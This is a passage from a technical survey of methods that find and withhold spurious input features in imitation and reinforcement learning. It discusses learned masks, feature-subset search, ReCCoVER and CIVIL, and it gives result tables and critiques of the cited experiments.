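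The method uses three networks. An encoder maps the observations to a vector e, a decoder predicts the next action aₜ from e, and an adversary predicts the previous action aₜ₋₁ from e. The adversary is trained to predict aₜ₋₁ as accurately as possible, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail and still keep the information the decoder needs to predict aₜ.

If the adversary received only e, the encoder would have to remove everything about the previous action. That would also remove much of what e says about the next action, since the two are usually similar. The adversary therefore receives the correct next action as well. The encoder gains nothing by removing information that the next action already reveals, so it removes only the excess. In the language of information theory, it maximises the entropy H(aₜ₋₁ | e, aₜ). The full objective is

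min over encoder and decoder, max over adversary: L(decoder(e), aₜ) + λ·KL − α·L(adversary(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

where L is squared error, e is a noisy sample around a mean μ, and λ and α set the balance between the terms. The KL term is an information bottleneck. It penalises the encoder for every bit it passes on, which discourages it from keeping other irrelevant details.

| Task | One time step | Two time steps | Two time steps with the adversarial method | Expert |
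|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

To check that the information was gone, they trained a separate network to recover the previous action in Hopper. Its squared error was 0.00038 for ordinary cloning and 0.00597 with the adversary (here without the bottleneck), about the same as guessing from the next action alone. With the adversary, the policy's error on held-out expert data was about ten times larger, but its return more than doubled, so held-out error again ranked the policies incorrectly.

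The result depends on how good the adversary is, since a stronger one might find information that a weaker one missed. The method also requires someone to know that the previous action is the problem. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement when the input was camera images.

### Masks that the network learns for itself

The methods above either rely on a person or a separate procedure to choose which feature to hide, or hide features at random or according to how much the policy needs them. In several methods from 2026, training itself determines which features are hidden.

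Senapati and Hanna give each input one learnable number θᵢ and multiply the input by a gate σ(θᵢ), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each gate starts at ½ and does not depend on the state. They train the gates with the ordinary reinforcement learning loss from either the actor or the critic. When they used both losses to train one shared set of gates, returns fell to nearly zero.

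They tested the gates on 12 simulated control tasks with 40 distracting inputs, 20 of random noise and 20 that were fixed linear functions of the agent's action. On average across the tasks, the gates recovered much of the performance lost to the distractors with each of three learning algorithms. In one reaching task, all but two gates ended near 0 or 1. In a harder swimming task, the gates stayed at intermediate values, though the relevant inputs still tended to rank higher.

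A small gate value doesn't guarantee that the network ignores a feature, because the next layer can compensate with a large weight. More seriously, training opens the gate for any feature that lowers the training loss, including a spurious cue.

In *TransMASK*, Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026) try to deal with this by making features compete for weight. They multiply the list of features s by a constant square matrix M and give the policy the result, z = Ms. The weights in each row of M add up to 1, so giving more to one feature means giving less to the others. Ordinary behavioural cloning trains the matrix along with the policy. If a distracting feature is a noisy copy of a relevant one, the relevant one predicts the action more reliably and should receive the weight. By the same reasoning, a cue that predicts the action better than the real cause would receive the weight instead. Parekh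 and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that accidental correlations in small datasets can produce the wrong matrix.

They tested TransMASK on simulated and real robot arms, with other objects on the table as distractors. The inputs included image features and the coordinates of boxes around each object. The mask learned to keep the boxes around the target object and goal and to suppress those around the table and background. TransMASK generally beat the alternatives. Its reported advantage in changed scenes is at least 30% in the paper's abstract but about 9% in the list of contributions. In the changed simulated scenes, every method's performance still fell by at least 45%. Parekh and colleagues suspect that small leftover weights on the image features, which mix relevant and irrelevant information, contributed to the drop.

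A constant mask can't hide a feature in one state and show it in another, even though a feature's relevance often changes between states. Parekh and colleagues chose a constant mask because irrelevant information can reach the policy through a mask computed from the input. A policy with a state-dependent mask typically has the form π(M(s) ⊙ s), where the network M reads the whole state s and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each part of it. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection, that M is itself learned and may pick out the wrong parts in states it wasn't trained on.

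Horsch and colleagues keep state-dependent masks. Their policy divides the image into pieces and uses attention, which lets each piece draw information from the others. A mask switches each link between two pieces on or off. In the first layer, the mask for a link depends only on the two pieces it connects, so a change elsewhere in the image can't affect it. Later layers can combine more of the image, but a penalty pushes the fraction of open paths through the network towards a target, normally 5%, which reduces the number of inputs the later masks depend on.

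They trained on 200 levels of each of ten video games and tested on 100 unseen levels. The sparse policy scored higher on unseen levels than the same attention network without masks in all ten games, while the ordinary input mask scored lower than the unmasked network in six, often by small margins. Three of the games show how much the benefit varies:

| Game | Network | Return on training levels | Return on unseen levels |
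|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | No mask | 5.33 | 3.85 |
| Dodgeball | Input mask | 6.81 | 4.86 |
| Dodgeball | Sparse attention | 13.24 | 10.95 |
| Bigfish | No mask | 14.42 | 11.32 |
| Bigfish | Input mask | 15.75 | 11.96 |
| Bigfish | Sparse attention | 26.51 | 21.61 |
| Maze | No mask | 5.78 | 4.88 |
| Maze | Input mask | 6.34 | 4.49 |
| Maze | Sparse attention | 9.77 | 5.41 |

These results are stronger evidence for the method than for the explanation of why it works. In Dodgeball, the sparse policy was almost twice as good as the input-masked one on the training levels, which means that much of its advantage came from learning the game better. In Maze, its score fell by 4.36 points on unseen levels, more than with either alternative. Horsch and colleagues expected little benefit there, because solving a maze requires looking at nearly all of it.

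### Comparing the techniques

All these techniques are difficult to apply to pixels because no single input corresponds to an object or a background. If someone knows where the cue appears, they can cover that part of the image, as de Haan and colleagues do with the dashboard in their thought experiment. Otherwise, the method has to find the region itself.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention from Action, for Action*, train a module called Seeker to do this. Seeker uses the task, the robot's own state and features from a pretrained vision model to find the image patches that help predict the expert's action. It keeps the smallest set of patches that holds 80% of its attention. The policy receives a crop around them, and training blends random textures into the image, most strongly outside the chosen region. Average success on three real-robot tasks was 76.7%, compared with 48.3%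 for the best alternative. When the lighting or background changed, it was 60%, compared with 20%. Horsch and colleagues' objection applies to Seeker because its mask depends on the image, but Seeker performed fairly well under these changes. Images from the camera on the robot's hand are not cropped, so a cue visible in them would still reach the policy.

The table shows whether each technique guarantees that the policy ignores the feature, whether it requires someone to name the feature, and whether it works on pixels.

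| Technique | Guarantees that the policy ignores the feature? | Must someone name the feature? | Works when pixels mix features together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Yes, unless other inputs reveal it | Yes | Only for a known region or a whole camera view |
| Masking with zeros | Yes, if the mask stays on in use and other inputs don't reveal it | Yes | Only for a known region or view |
| Randomising | Only if random values continue in use and other inputs don't reveal it; otherwise approximately | Yes | Only for a known region or view |
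| Dropout | No | No, if it hides inputs at random | It can hide patches or views, but not a cue spread across them |
| Adversary | No | Yes, with its value recorded in the training data | Possible in principle; no significant gain in Wen and colleagues' tests |
| Constant learned mask | No | No | Poorly; it needs separate features |
| State-dependent learned mask | No | No | Yes, with mixed results |

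Every technique that can guarantee a feature is withheld requires someone to specify the feature first. Learned masks avoid this requirement by using the training loss to select features, but this method cannot separate a spurious cue from a cause when both predict the action equally well.

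## Finding which features to withhold

Before anyone can withhold a spurious cue, they have to know which feature it is, and the training data often don't contain the answer. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, use the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Suppose the bowl is always 10 cm to the left of the cup. If c and b are their positions in centimetres, then c = b + 10, and for any number w the rule

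target = (1 − w)c + w(b + 10)

sends the hand to the cup in every demonstration. With w = 0 the robot goes by the cup, and with w = 1 it goes by the bowl. Recording more demonstrations doesn't help as long as the bowl keeps its place. If someone later moves the bowl 20 cm, the hand misses by 20w cm. Dai and colleagues prove a general version for linear policies. When some inputs are exact linear functions of others, infinitely many sets of weights fit the demonstrations, and they give different actions once the relation changes.

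Most real correlations have exceptions, and a fixed dataset can be enough to reduce causal confusion, but only if it includes some of them. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained agents on fixed datasets in which a few rare examples broke the correlation. Causal confusion decreased as training went on, and decreased faster when training favoured the examples the model was most uncertain about.

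Statistical tests for causes have a different problem, which is that they can reject the real causes. A common test counts a feature as a cause of the expert's action if it still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar with the previous action added to the input as a spurious cue. The two real causes, the car's position and velocity, carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits of extra information, and the cue carried 0.027. All three values are close to zero, so the test would reject the real causes along with the cue. Position and velocity add nothing because the previous state and action determine them exactly. The test would also reject any input that never changes, such as a fixed goal, for the same reason.

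An intervention supplies the missing evidence. If someone moves the bowl, leaves the cup where it is and asks the expert to continue, the expert still reaches for the cup. Setting every feature by hand is rarely practical, so researchers have looked for interventions that take less work.

### Training on random subsets, then testing them

De Haan and colleagues let the policy itself do the intervening. They first train one network to imitate the expert with many different subsets of the features visible. A list G has one entry per feature, 1 if the feature is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the policy is

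π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the square brackets join the results into one input. The input includes G to identify the hidden features. During training, G is drawn at random, with all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features equally likely.

This produces a feature-parametrised policy, but all its training data still come from the expert, so its training error can't show which subset is right. The next stage is to collect new evidence by running the policy with different subsets. The policy should earn lower returns with subsets that make it rely on a spurious cue.

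Testing every subset would take too long. Hopper has 14 features in these experiments, which makes 16,384 subsets, and the 30 features used for Pong make about a billion. De Haan and colleagues therefore assume that each feature makes its own separate contribution to the score of a subset:

score(G) = b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ

The search models the return as a linear function of which features the subset includes (called a linear energy), so it has to estimate only n + 1 numbers. It starts with every weight at zero, so all subsets are equally likely. In each round it draws a subset with probability proportional to exp(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ), runs the policy for one episode with that subset, and refits the weights to all the returns so far by linear regression. At the end it picks the most probable subset, which consists of the features with positive weights.

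Assuming that each feature contributes separately to the return can mislead the search early on. Suppose the policy earns 10 with only the real cause visible, 6 whenever the cue is visible, and 0 with neither. Across the four subsets, showing the cue raises the average return from 5 to 6, even though the best subset leaves it out. But showing the cause raises the average by 5, so the search soon draws mostly subsets that include the cause. Among those, the cue lowers the return from 10 to 6, so its weight should turn negative.

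If an expert is available to answer questions, the search does not need returns. It runs the policy with random subsets of the features and finds the states where the actions differ most between subsets. For example, the actions would differ when a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off. The expert then gives the correct action for each of these states, and the search scores each subset by how well its actions match the expert's.

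The search that used returns needed only tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper to nearly match policies trained without the cue. GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy in the environment until it behaves like the expert, took about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. De Haan and colleagues checked that the search had kept the true causes and dropped the previous action in both tasks.

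The dropout baseline runs the same network, trained on the same random subsets of features, with every feature visible. It beat ordinary cloning in MountainCar and Hopper but did clearly worse than the search, so much of the search's benefit comes from choosing a subset. With expert queries, the search closed only part of the gap, but it used far fewer queries than DAgger, which repeatedly has the expert label states the learner reaches. To get similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

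For the Atari games, De Haan and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. The lists had 30 entries for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Using return to search for which entries to withhold improved performance in all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policies matched those that used the same compression but never had the cue. Expert queries didn't work on Atari, which they think is because agreement with the expert is too imperfect a stand-in for reward.

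### Do the features have to be separate?

Hiding an input removes a cue without losing other information only if that input contains the cue and nothing else. To test how much this matters, de Haan and colleagues multiplied MountainCar's three inputs (position, velocity and previous action) by a fixed random rotation, so that each new input was a mixture of all three. The rotation preserved all the information, but hiding one new input now removed part of the information about each original input.

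| Evidence used to choose the subset | Reward with separate inputs | Reward with rotated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes of running the policy | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

Rotation lowered the reward in both cases, as expected, though a difference of 8 points in one small task is modest.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that the features don't need to be separate. They prove that the rule connecting the true causes to the expert's action is still well defined when the causes influence one another. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because even if the expert's rule is well defined, when one image feature responds to both the target and a distractor, no mask can remove the distractor and keep the target.

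Chen and colleagues' experiment is still encouraging. A simulated two-armed robot had to pick up a red cube and pass it to its other hand. During training, six other cubes lay on the table, always in the same colours and places. These were removed for the test. Chen and colleagues added random masks and the search by return to ACT, a standard imitation method that predicts several actions at a time.

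| Policy | Success with the extra cubes | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| ACT trained with masks, using the mask found by the search | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| The same network with a random mask | not reported | 0.48 |
| The same network with no mask | not reported | 0.02 |
| ACT trained on scenes with varied extra cubes (best version) | not reported | 0.91 |

A random mask doubled ACT's success rate to 0.48, and the search raised it to 0.82. The 0.02 result is weaker evidence against dropout than it seems. The masks cover 153,600 image features and hide about half of them in any training example, so the network had almost no practice with all of them visible.

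Whether this was causal confusion is also debatable. Cubes that never move give no information about which way the arm should go, so ACT may have failed because the image looked unfamiliar. The search also needs episode returns to choose a mask, and if those episodes ran without the extra cubes, part of the gain came from choosing the mask under test conditions.

### Checking a policy state by state

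All of these searches choose one subset for the whole task. Gajcin and Dusparic designed ReCCoVER for tasks in which the right subset changes from one region to another. It takes a policy π already trained with reinforcement learning and looks for states where π relies on a harmful cue.

To save effort, the method checks only critical states, so it misses mistakes made in other states. A state s is critical if V_π(s) > V_π(s′) for every state s′ that the agent can reach from it in one action, where V_π is the policy's value function. These tend to be states just before a large reward, such as a taxi standing at its destination with the passenger aboard.

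Next, ReCCoVER trains a feature-parametrised policy for comparison. The policy takes the same input as de Haan and colleagues' policy, the masked state plus the mask, but learns from reward with DQN instead of imitating an expert. ReCCoVER draws one feature subset for each whole episode, and each update uses only stored experience from that subset. Because DQN learns values, the policy might do badly with a subset even when it contains everything needed to choose the right action, as in Jong and Stone's four-state example.

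In the third step, ReCCoVER creates alternative environments by starting from a critical state and forcing one feature f to a value v, an intervention written do(f → v). With N features and M values each, there are N × M such environments per state, so ReCCoVER keeps only those that start in an unusual state. It scores a state's novelty as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state appears in a record of the agent's experience, or as 1 if it never appears. Gajcin and Dusparic required a novelty above 0.9. Since 1/√2 is about 0.71, only states that appear at most once in the record could qualify.

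Finally, ReCCoVER runs π and each of the comparison policies in every alternative environment for k steps. It reports causal confusion if some subset G′ does much better than π:

return of π ≪ return of π_G(G′)

An intervention can make the task impossible, for instance by moving the goal out of reach, so a low return for π does not by itself show that π relies on a spurious cue. If the task is impossible, every comparison policy also fails, and ReCCoVER reports nothing. If a comparison policy succeeds, the task can be solved without the features withheld from that policy.

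However, if no subset on the list can handle the situation, the rule can't distinguish a confused policy from an impossible task. Gajcin and Dusparic also don't specify how large the difference in return should be. They assume that failure brings a large penalty, which makes bad outcomes easy to spot.

### The taxi and the traffic light

ReCCoVER was tested in two small simulated worlds. The first is the 5 × 5 taxi problem with one extra feature, a passenger descriptor strongly correlated with the passenger's destination. A taxi can rely on the descriptor instead of the destination, but this fails when a passenger doesn't fit the pattern. The destination is always reliable, so the taxi never needs the descriptor.

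In the second world, the agent drives along a grid towards a goal, with a traffic light on the way and another car in front. At each step the agent either moves forward or stays where it is. The other car obeys the light and drives on whenever it can, so copying it usually works, but copying is a mistake if that car runs a red light or stops at a green one. The agent still can't ignore the other car completely, because it has to avoid hitting it.

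| | Taxi | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Taxi's row and column, passenger's location, destination, passenger descriptor | Agent's location, goal's location, other car's location and current action, light's location and colour |
| Reward per step | −1 | −1 |
| Other rewards | +10 for picking up the passenger, +20 for delivering them | +10 for crossing the light correctly, +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a crash or running a red light |
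| End of episode | Delivery, or 200 steps | Crash or red-light violation, or 200 steps at most |
| Spurious cue | Passenger descriptor | Other car's action, at the light |
| Subsets tried | All features; no descriptor; no destination; neither | All features; no light colour; no action of the other car |
| Steps per test (k) | 3 | 1 |
| Critical states | 16 | 2 |
| Average alternative environments per critical state | 8.81 | 14 |
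| Critical states with confusion detected | 4 | 1 |

Gajcin and Dusparic randomised the true cause during training to get policies that were certain to be confused. They trained one taxi policy with a random destination, so it had to rely on the descriptor, and one driving policy with a random light colour, so it had to follow the other car.

The taxi's 16 critical states were places to pick up or drop off the passenger. ReCCoVER detected confusion in four of them, one for each destination, where the taxi was about to drop off the passenger. When the test changed the destination but not the descriptor, the confused policy did badly, while the comparison policy without the descriptor did much better. ReCCoVER found no confusion at pick-up, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

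In the traffic world, one critical state was at the light and the other was one step from the goal. ReCCoVER detected confusion at the light, in an environment where the light was red but the other car drove on. The confused policy followed the other car through the red light, while the comparison policy, which did not receive the other car's action as an input, stopped. Near the goal, the light no longer affects the right action, so there was no confusion to detect.

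These answers are correct, but the test was easy because a policy trained on a random destination can't have learned to use it. Ordinary training would probably produce partial reliance on both features, which is harder to detect. Gajcin and Dusparic report results only for the deliberately confused policies and for versions retrained with the suggested features, and ReCCoVER found no confusion in the retrained versions. Neither result shows how often ReCCoVER would detect confusion that arose by accident.

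Gajcin and Dusparic also tried only four of the 32 possible feature subsets in the taxi world and three of the 64 in the traffic world. They picked subsets from which a policy could learn at least part of the task. Someone who can draw up such a short list already has a good idea of what the cue is. ReCCoVER finds individual states, so a person had to look at the environments where it detected confusion and decide where each region began and ended. The regions they chose were all states after the pick-up in the taxi world and those where the agent is at a red light in the traffic world. Gajcin and Dusparic describe the work as exploratory and hope to automate this step.

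### Randomising the start or the actions

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that requires control over how each demonstration starts, but no rewards or extra questions to the expert. The experimenter draws the starting state at random and records what the expert does from there. For each observed feature, a statistical test then checks whether any variable in the starting state is related to both that feature and the expert's next few actions. If none is, the algorithm masks the feature.

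The start of a drive differs from later moments because it is drawn at random, so no earlier event can have influenced both the road and the brake light. Halfway through the drive, nearly everything the driver can see is correlated because of shared history. If the light is unrelated to the state of the road at the start, the algorithm can mask it.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited recordings, the algorithm almost surely never masks a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes that causes work the same way at every time step, that the expert reacts only to features reflecting the underlying state and does so within a fixed number of steps, and that the probabilities meet some technical conditions. In practice, the experimenter must know the true starting state and have reasonably separate features.

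The algorithm isn't guaranteed to remove every spurious cue, because a cue that reflects the starting state can pass the test and stay in the input. For example, the algorithm would keep the taxi's passenger descriptor if the destination at the start determined it.

They tested this on images of CartPole and of Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target. A coloured square or a moving dot in the corner of the image showed the expert's previous action. The masked policies did far better than ordinary cloning in both tasks. Masking worked nearly as well as covering the corner by hand on CartPole, but it fell short of that on Reacher, probably because the autoencoder hadn't fully separated the dot from the arm.

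Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, randomise the agent's actions instead. They record 160 runs of 200 steps each, 80 under a simple probing policy and 80 under uniformly random actions. They then compare how much each input changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps, and mask the inputs whose changes look the same in both sets of runs. This takes 32,000 steps and happens once, before the main training. The table shows average returns over five runs with the hardest set of distracting inputs.

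| Task | All inputs | Inputs kept by the test | Only the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (walking) | 414 | 842 | 785 |
| Cheetah (running) | 63 | 436 | 472 |
| Reacher | 8 | 907 | 925 |

In 11 of 12 settings, the masked agents matched agents given only the true state. Choosing inputs by their correlation with the agent's actions often worked worse than keeping all of them. Masking didn't always help. With a medium set of distractors, the walker scored 902 with all inputs and 792 with the mask.

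This method finds the features the agent can change, so it suits tasks like these, where the distractors run independently of the agent and everything useful responds to its actions. In other tasks, the features an agent can change aren't always the ones it needs. In driving, the method would keep the brake light, which turns on when the driver brakes, and withhold the traffic light, which the driver can't change but has to obey.

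### Choosing features by the decisions they separate

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, start by identifying the features the policy needs. Their features are concepts, yes-or-no statements that a person can understand, such as "the paddle is above the middle". A concept is relevant to decisions if removing it would make two states that require different actions look identical.

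To measure this, they compare action values. The distance between states s and s′ is the largest difference, over all actions a, between Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a). If ε is the largest distance between any two states that look identical under the chosen concepts, then the best policy using those concepts loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the optimal policy. With γ = 0.99 this is 20,000ε, so the guarantee says little unless ε is tiny. Finding the best set of concepts is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large instance. They use an optimisation program that works on states sampled from the agent's own runs.

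They allowed each policy a quarter of the available concepts. With perfectly accurate concept readings, their method beat the best of three simpler selection rules in four of five tasks, by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world and 5% in the game Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. On a bird-recognition dataset with 312 concepts, 80 automatically chosen concepts performed within 0.6% of the 112 that people had picked. Simply choosing the concepts that vary most also reproduced the human selection there.

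The method requires someone to supply the concepts and an already trained policy to supply the action values. If that policy relies on a spurious cue, its values may be wrong in exactly the states that matter. The experiments also don't test what happens when a correlation breaks. In the taxi world, if every sampled passenger fits the pattern, the descriptor and the destination separate the same pairs of states, so the method has no basis for selecting the destination over the descriptor.

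### Asking people what matters

Dai and colleagues ask the expert which features matter, because the expert usually knows why they acted as they did. In their method, CIVIL, the person teaching a robot attaches small printed markers to the important objects and names others aloud during the demonstration. A vision model finds these objects in the camera images, and everything outside the boxes around them is set to zero during training. The robot also learns to predict the markers' positions.

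A second network learns to extract the same features from the full, unmasked images, so the finished robot works without markers or spoken hints. This weakens the protection, because if the bowl stands beside the cup in all these images, the second network can learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. Dai and colleagues can add "play data", which can break this correlation. These are images of rearranged objects with markers and names but no demonstrated actions, and they take much less effort to collect than demonstrations.

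In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right side of the table in training. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time. In four tasks with a real robot arm, other objects were in predictable places during training and in random places during testing. CIVIL had the highest success rate in all four.

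Marking takes time that the teacher could spend on more demonstrations, so Dai and colleagues also ran a study with ten people. Each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. People gave about 11 demonstrations without markers and about 9 with them. Trained on seven minutes of pooled data each, CIVIL succeeded more than 77% of the time and ordinary cloning about 40%. Some of this gain probably has little to do with spurious cues. Cloning failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests, against 15% for CIVIL, and Dai and colleagues attribute this to the marker positions making the robot more precise.

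*GABRIL* (2025) uses the direction of a person's gaze to discourage an imitation policy from relying on irrelevant parts of the image, so the person doesn't have to decide what to mark.

People can also make mistakes when marking. Dai and colleagues warn that a teacher may forget an important object or name an irrelevant one, especially in a task with many parts. Naming an extra object leaves a possible spurious cue in the robot's input, but forgetting one means the robot has to learn the task without information the teacher was using.

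## Withholding features only in some parts of the state space

ReCCoVER ends with a piece of advice: a region S* and the features that a policy should use there. To follow it, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) train a new policy and randomise features only in the states where the policy should ignore them. Let F(s) be the set of features the policy may use in state s, with one set inside S* and another outside. Written out in full, a training step goes like this:

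1. The trainer builds the policy's input x̃ from the true state s. Feature i keeps its true value sᵢ if it belongs to F(s), and gets a random value zᵢ if it doesn't.
2. The policy picks an action a from x̃.
3. The environment works out the reward and the next state s′ from s and a. A taxi that receives a random destination still has to drive to the real one.
4. The trainer builds the next input x̃′ from s′, using F(s′). If the action crossed the border of S*, this is a different set of features.
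5. The learning algorithm updates the policy from x̃, a, the reward and x̃′.

The randomising stops when training does. In use, the policy receives the true value of every feature in every state.

Only the trainer has to know where S* is. Gajcin and Dusparic's retrained networks have one input per feature, five in the taxi world and six in the traffic world, so no input indicates which features are currently random. The network has to infer from the state itself which features are reliable.

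### Recognising the region

Suppose a feature y is random inside S* and true outside, and let x stand for the features that always keep their true values. Let q be the probability that the state is inside S*, given x and y. A network that learns the right action a by minimising squared error ends up predicting

E[a | x, y] = q · E[a | x, inside S*] + (1 − q) · E[a | x, y, outside S*]

The first term doesn't involve y, because y is an independent random draw inside S*. If x is enough to tell whether a state is in S*, q is always 0 or 1, and the network ignores y inside S* and uses it fully outside. If q is ½, half of the prediction comes from a rule that relies on y, even inside S*. So the policy must be able to recognise S* from features that training leaves intact.

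The taxi world meets this condition. The region is every state in which the passenger is in the taxi. The passenger's location always keeps its true value, so it shows whether a state is in the region.

The traffic world is less clear, because the region S* consists of states where the agent is at a red light, and the light's colour is random in other states. Gajcin and Dusparic first describe the colour as random everywhere outside S*, which would include the junction when the light is green, and then as random when the agent is not at the light. Under the first description, suppose the light is red half the time, the other car always drives on at green, and each random feature takes its two values equally often. A real red light then produces the input "red light, car driving" a quarter of the time (½ × ½), and a green light with a scrambled colour produces it another quarter of the time.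 For that input q is ½, and a cloned policy would learn to drive half the time.

An agent that learns from reward could get around this. The input "green" only appears at the junction when the light really is green, so the agent can wait for it. Waiting adds about one step per crossing in training and none in use, when the input always shows the true colour.

Even when the border is clear, the network learns it only from the states it encounters in training, so Horsch and colleagues' objection to learned masks applies here too. A network trained at one junction may not apply a person's definition of "at a red light" at another, even if that definition is correct for every possible state.

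### Values at the border

A method that learns values faces a further problem, because it estimates the worth of an action partly from the next state:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(x̃′, a′)

When the action crosses the border, x̃ and x̃′ have different features withheld. Jong and Stone's four-state example shows when this does damage. The first action sets a variable Y, which determines whether the second action can earn 3 points (the good state) or 1 (the poor state). If training randomises Y only at the first step, the good and poor states keep separate values. Action A is then worth 0 + 3 = 3 and action B is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent correctly picks A.

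If training randomises Y only at the second step, the good and poor states share one estimated value v, so A appears to be worth v and B 1 + v. The agent therefore wrongly picks B at the first step, even though it has every feature available there. Withholding a feature in one region can thus spoil earlier decisions that affect the feature.

Randomising the taxi's destination before the pick-up is safe by this test, because the taxi can't change its destination, but it adds noise to the training targets. If the ride takes 4 moves to one destination and 10 to another, two pick-ups that look identical have targets about 6 points apart. Learning has to average over these targets, which may slow it down.

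Hierarchical methods, such as the one in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, do not need to recognise the region, because the hierarchy tracks which subtask is running. But someone has to divide the task into subtasks first, and the division has to stay in place when the policy is deployed.

### Retraining the taxi and traffic policies

Outside S*, Gajcin and Dusparic keep the features the original confused policy used. In the taxi world, the retrained policy therefore receives the passenger descriptor until the pick-up, even though the taxi never needs it.

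| | Taxi | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Region S* | Passenger aboard | Agent at a red light |
| Random inside S* | Passenger descriptor | Other car's action |
| Random outside S* | Destination | Light's colour |
| Critical states, before and after retraining | 16, 16 | 2, 1 |
| Average alternative environments per critical state, before and after | 8.81, 8.43 | 14, 15 |
| Critical states with confusion detected, before and after | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |

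ReCCoVER detected no confusion in either retrained policy. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that the policies no longer rely on spurious correlations, but they changed too much at once to show that withholding the cue was the reason.

In the taxi world, the confused policy came from randomising the destination in every state. Retraining hid the descriptor after the pick-up but also restored the true destination, so the policy might well have improved even with the descriptor still visible. The experiment lacks a comparison with a policy trained on all five features with nothing randomised.

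The traffic world has the same problem, since the retrained policy got the light's colour back at the junction, and the traffic also changed. Gajcin and Dusparic retrained the policy among cars that sometimes run the red light, so that it would encounter all the necessary situations. Copying the car ahead then sometimes loses the agent 10 points and ends the episode, so reward alone gives the agent a reason to use the light. A policy with all six features might have learned to stop too. In principle, withholding the other car's action should be enough without the change in traffic, because copying a random action at a red light would also bring penalties. Gajcin and Dusparic don't report retraining among cars that always obey the light, which would be needed to test this.

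The traffic check also covered less after retraining, because ReCCoVER picks critical states using the policy's own values and found one instead of two. Gajcin and Dusparic don't specify whether the remaining state was the one at the light or the one next to the goal. If it was the one next to the goal, the second check didn't cover the situation in which the first policy had failed.

They report no returns for any of these policies, so the effect on task performance is unknown, but episode lengths suggest that the retrained taxi policy still does its task. It took 916 steps over 100 episodes, and the confused one took 920. A taxi episode ends only on delivery or after 200 steps, so the retrained policy must have completed the delivery in at least 96 episodes. Both traffic policies took 1,500 steps over 100 episodes, but a crash also ends a traffic episode, so these lengths don't rule out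 failures.

Neither world may need features withheld only in some states. The taxi could do without the descriptor everywhere. In the traffic world, Gajcin and Dusparic write that the agent needs the other car's current action to avoid a collision, but they also list the subset without it among those that let the agent learn the full task when the other car obeys the light. An agent that sees the other car's location could probably stay safe by never entering the square that car occupies, though this would take a few extra steps.

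### Weakening a feature during changes of movement

Robot arms give a stronger reason to treat a feature differently from moment to moment. Many policies receive camera images and proprioception, the robot's readings of its own body. Researchers disagree about whether these readings help, and *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) removes them everywhere. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* that this depends on what the arm is doing. The readings help the arm stay on course while it continues a movement, but when it is about to start a new one, it has to find an object, and the readings contain no information about where objects are.

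They tested this by switching policies during a simulated task in which a robot had to pick up a part and fit it onto a base. A policy that used only images controlled the robot, except for ten consecutive time steps when a policy trained on both images and proprioception chose the actions. Switching during a steady movement made little difference to the success rate, but switching while the robot was locating the base or fitting the part lowered it noticeably.

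This shows when the second policy goes wrong, but it's weaker evidence about why, because those are also the hardest moments in the task, and any inferior policy would probably do the most harm there. Lu and colleagues attribute the failure to the training error that the two inputs share. The network processes images and readings in separate branches, then combines the results into a predicted action â. With squared error, the gradient that trains the image branch is proportional to the remaining error, â − a. The readings are a few clean numbers, while the images barely change from one step to the next, so the network learns to fit the expert's actions from the readings first. If that cuts the remaining error to a tenth, the image branch's gradient also falls to about a tenth, other things being equal.

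Their remedy, Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), slows down learning in the proprioceptive branch when the robot is changing from one movement to another. It first divides each demonstration into stretches of steady movement. For each step in a stretch, it compares the direction of that step with the direction of the stretch as a whole, using a cost of roughly

d = −cos(change in position) − α · cos(change in orientation)

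where each cosine is between the step's change and the whole stretch's change, and α is 1. A third term, with a tiny weight, covers the gripper's opening and closing. An algorithm then chooses the division points that give the lowest total cost.

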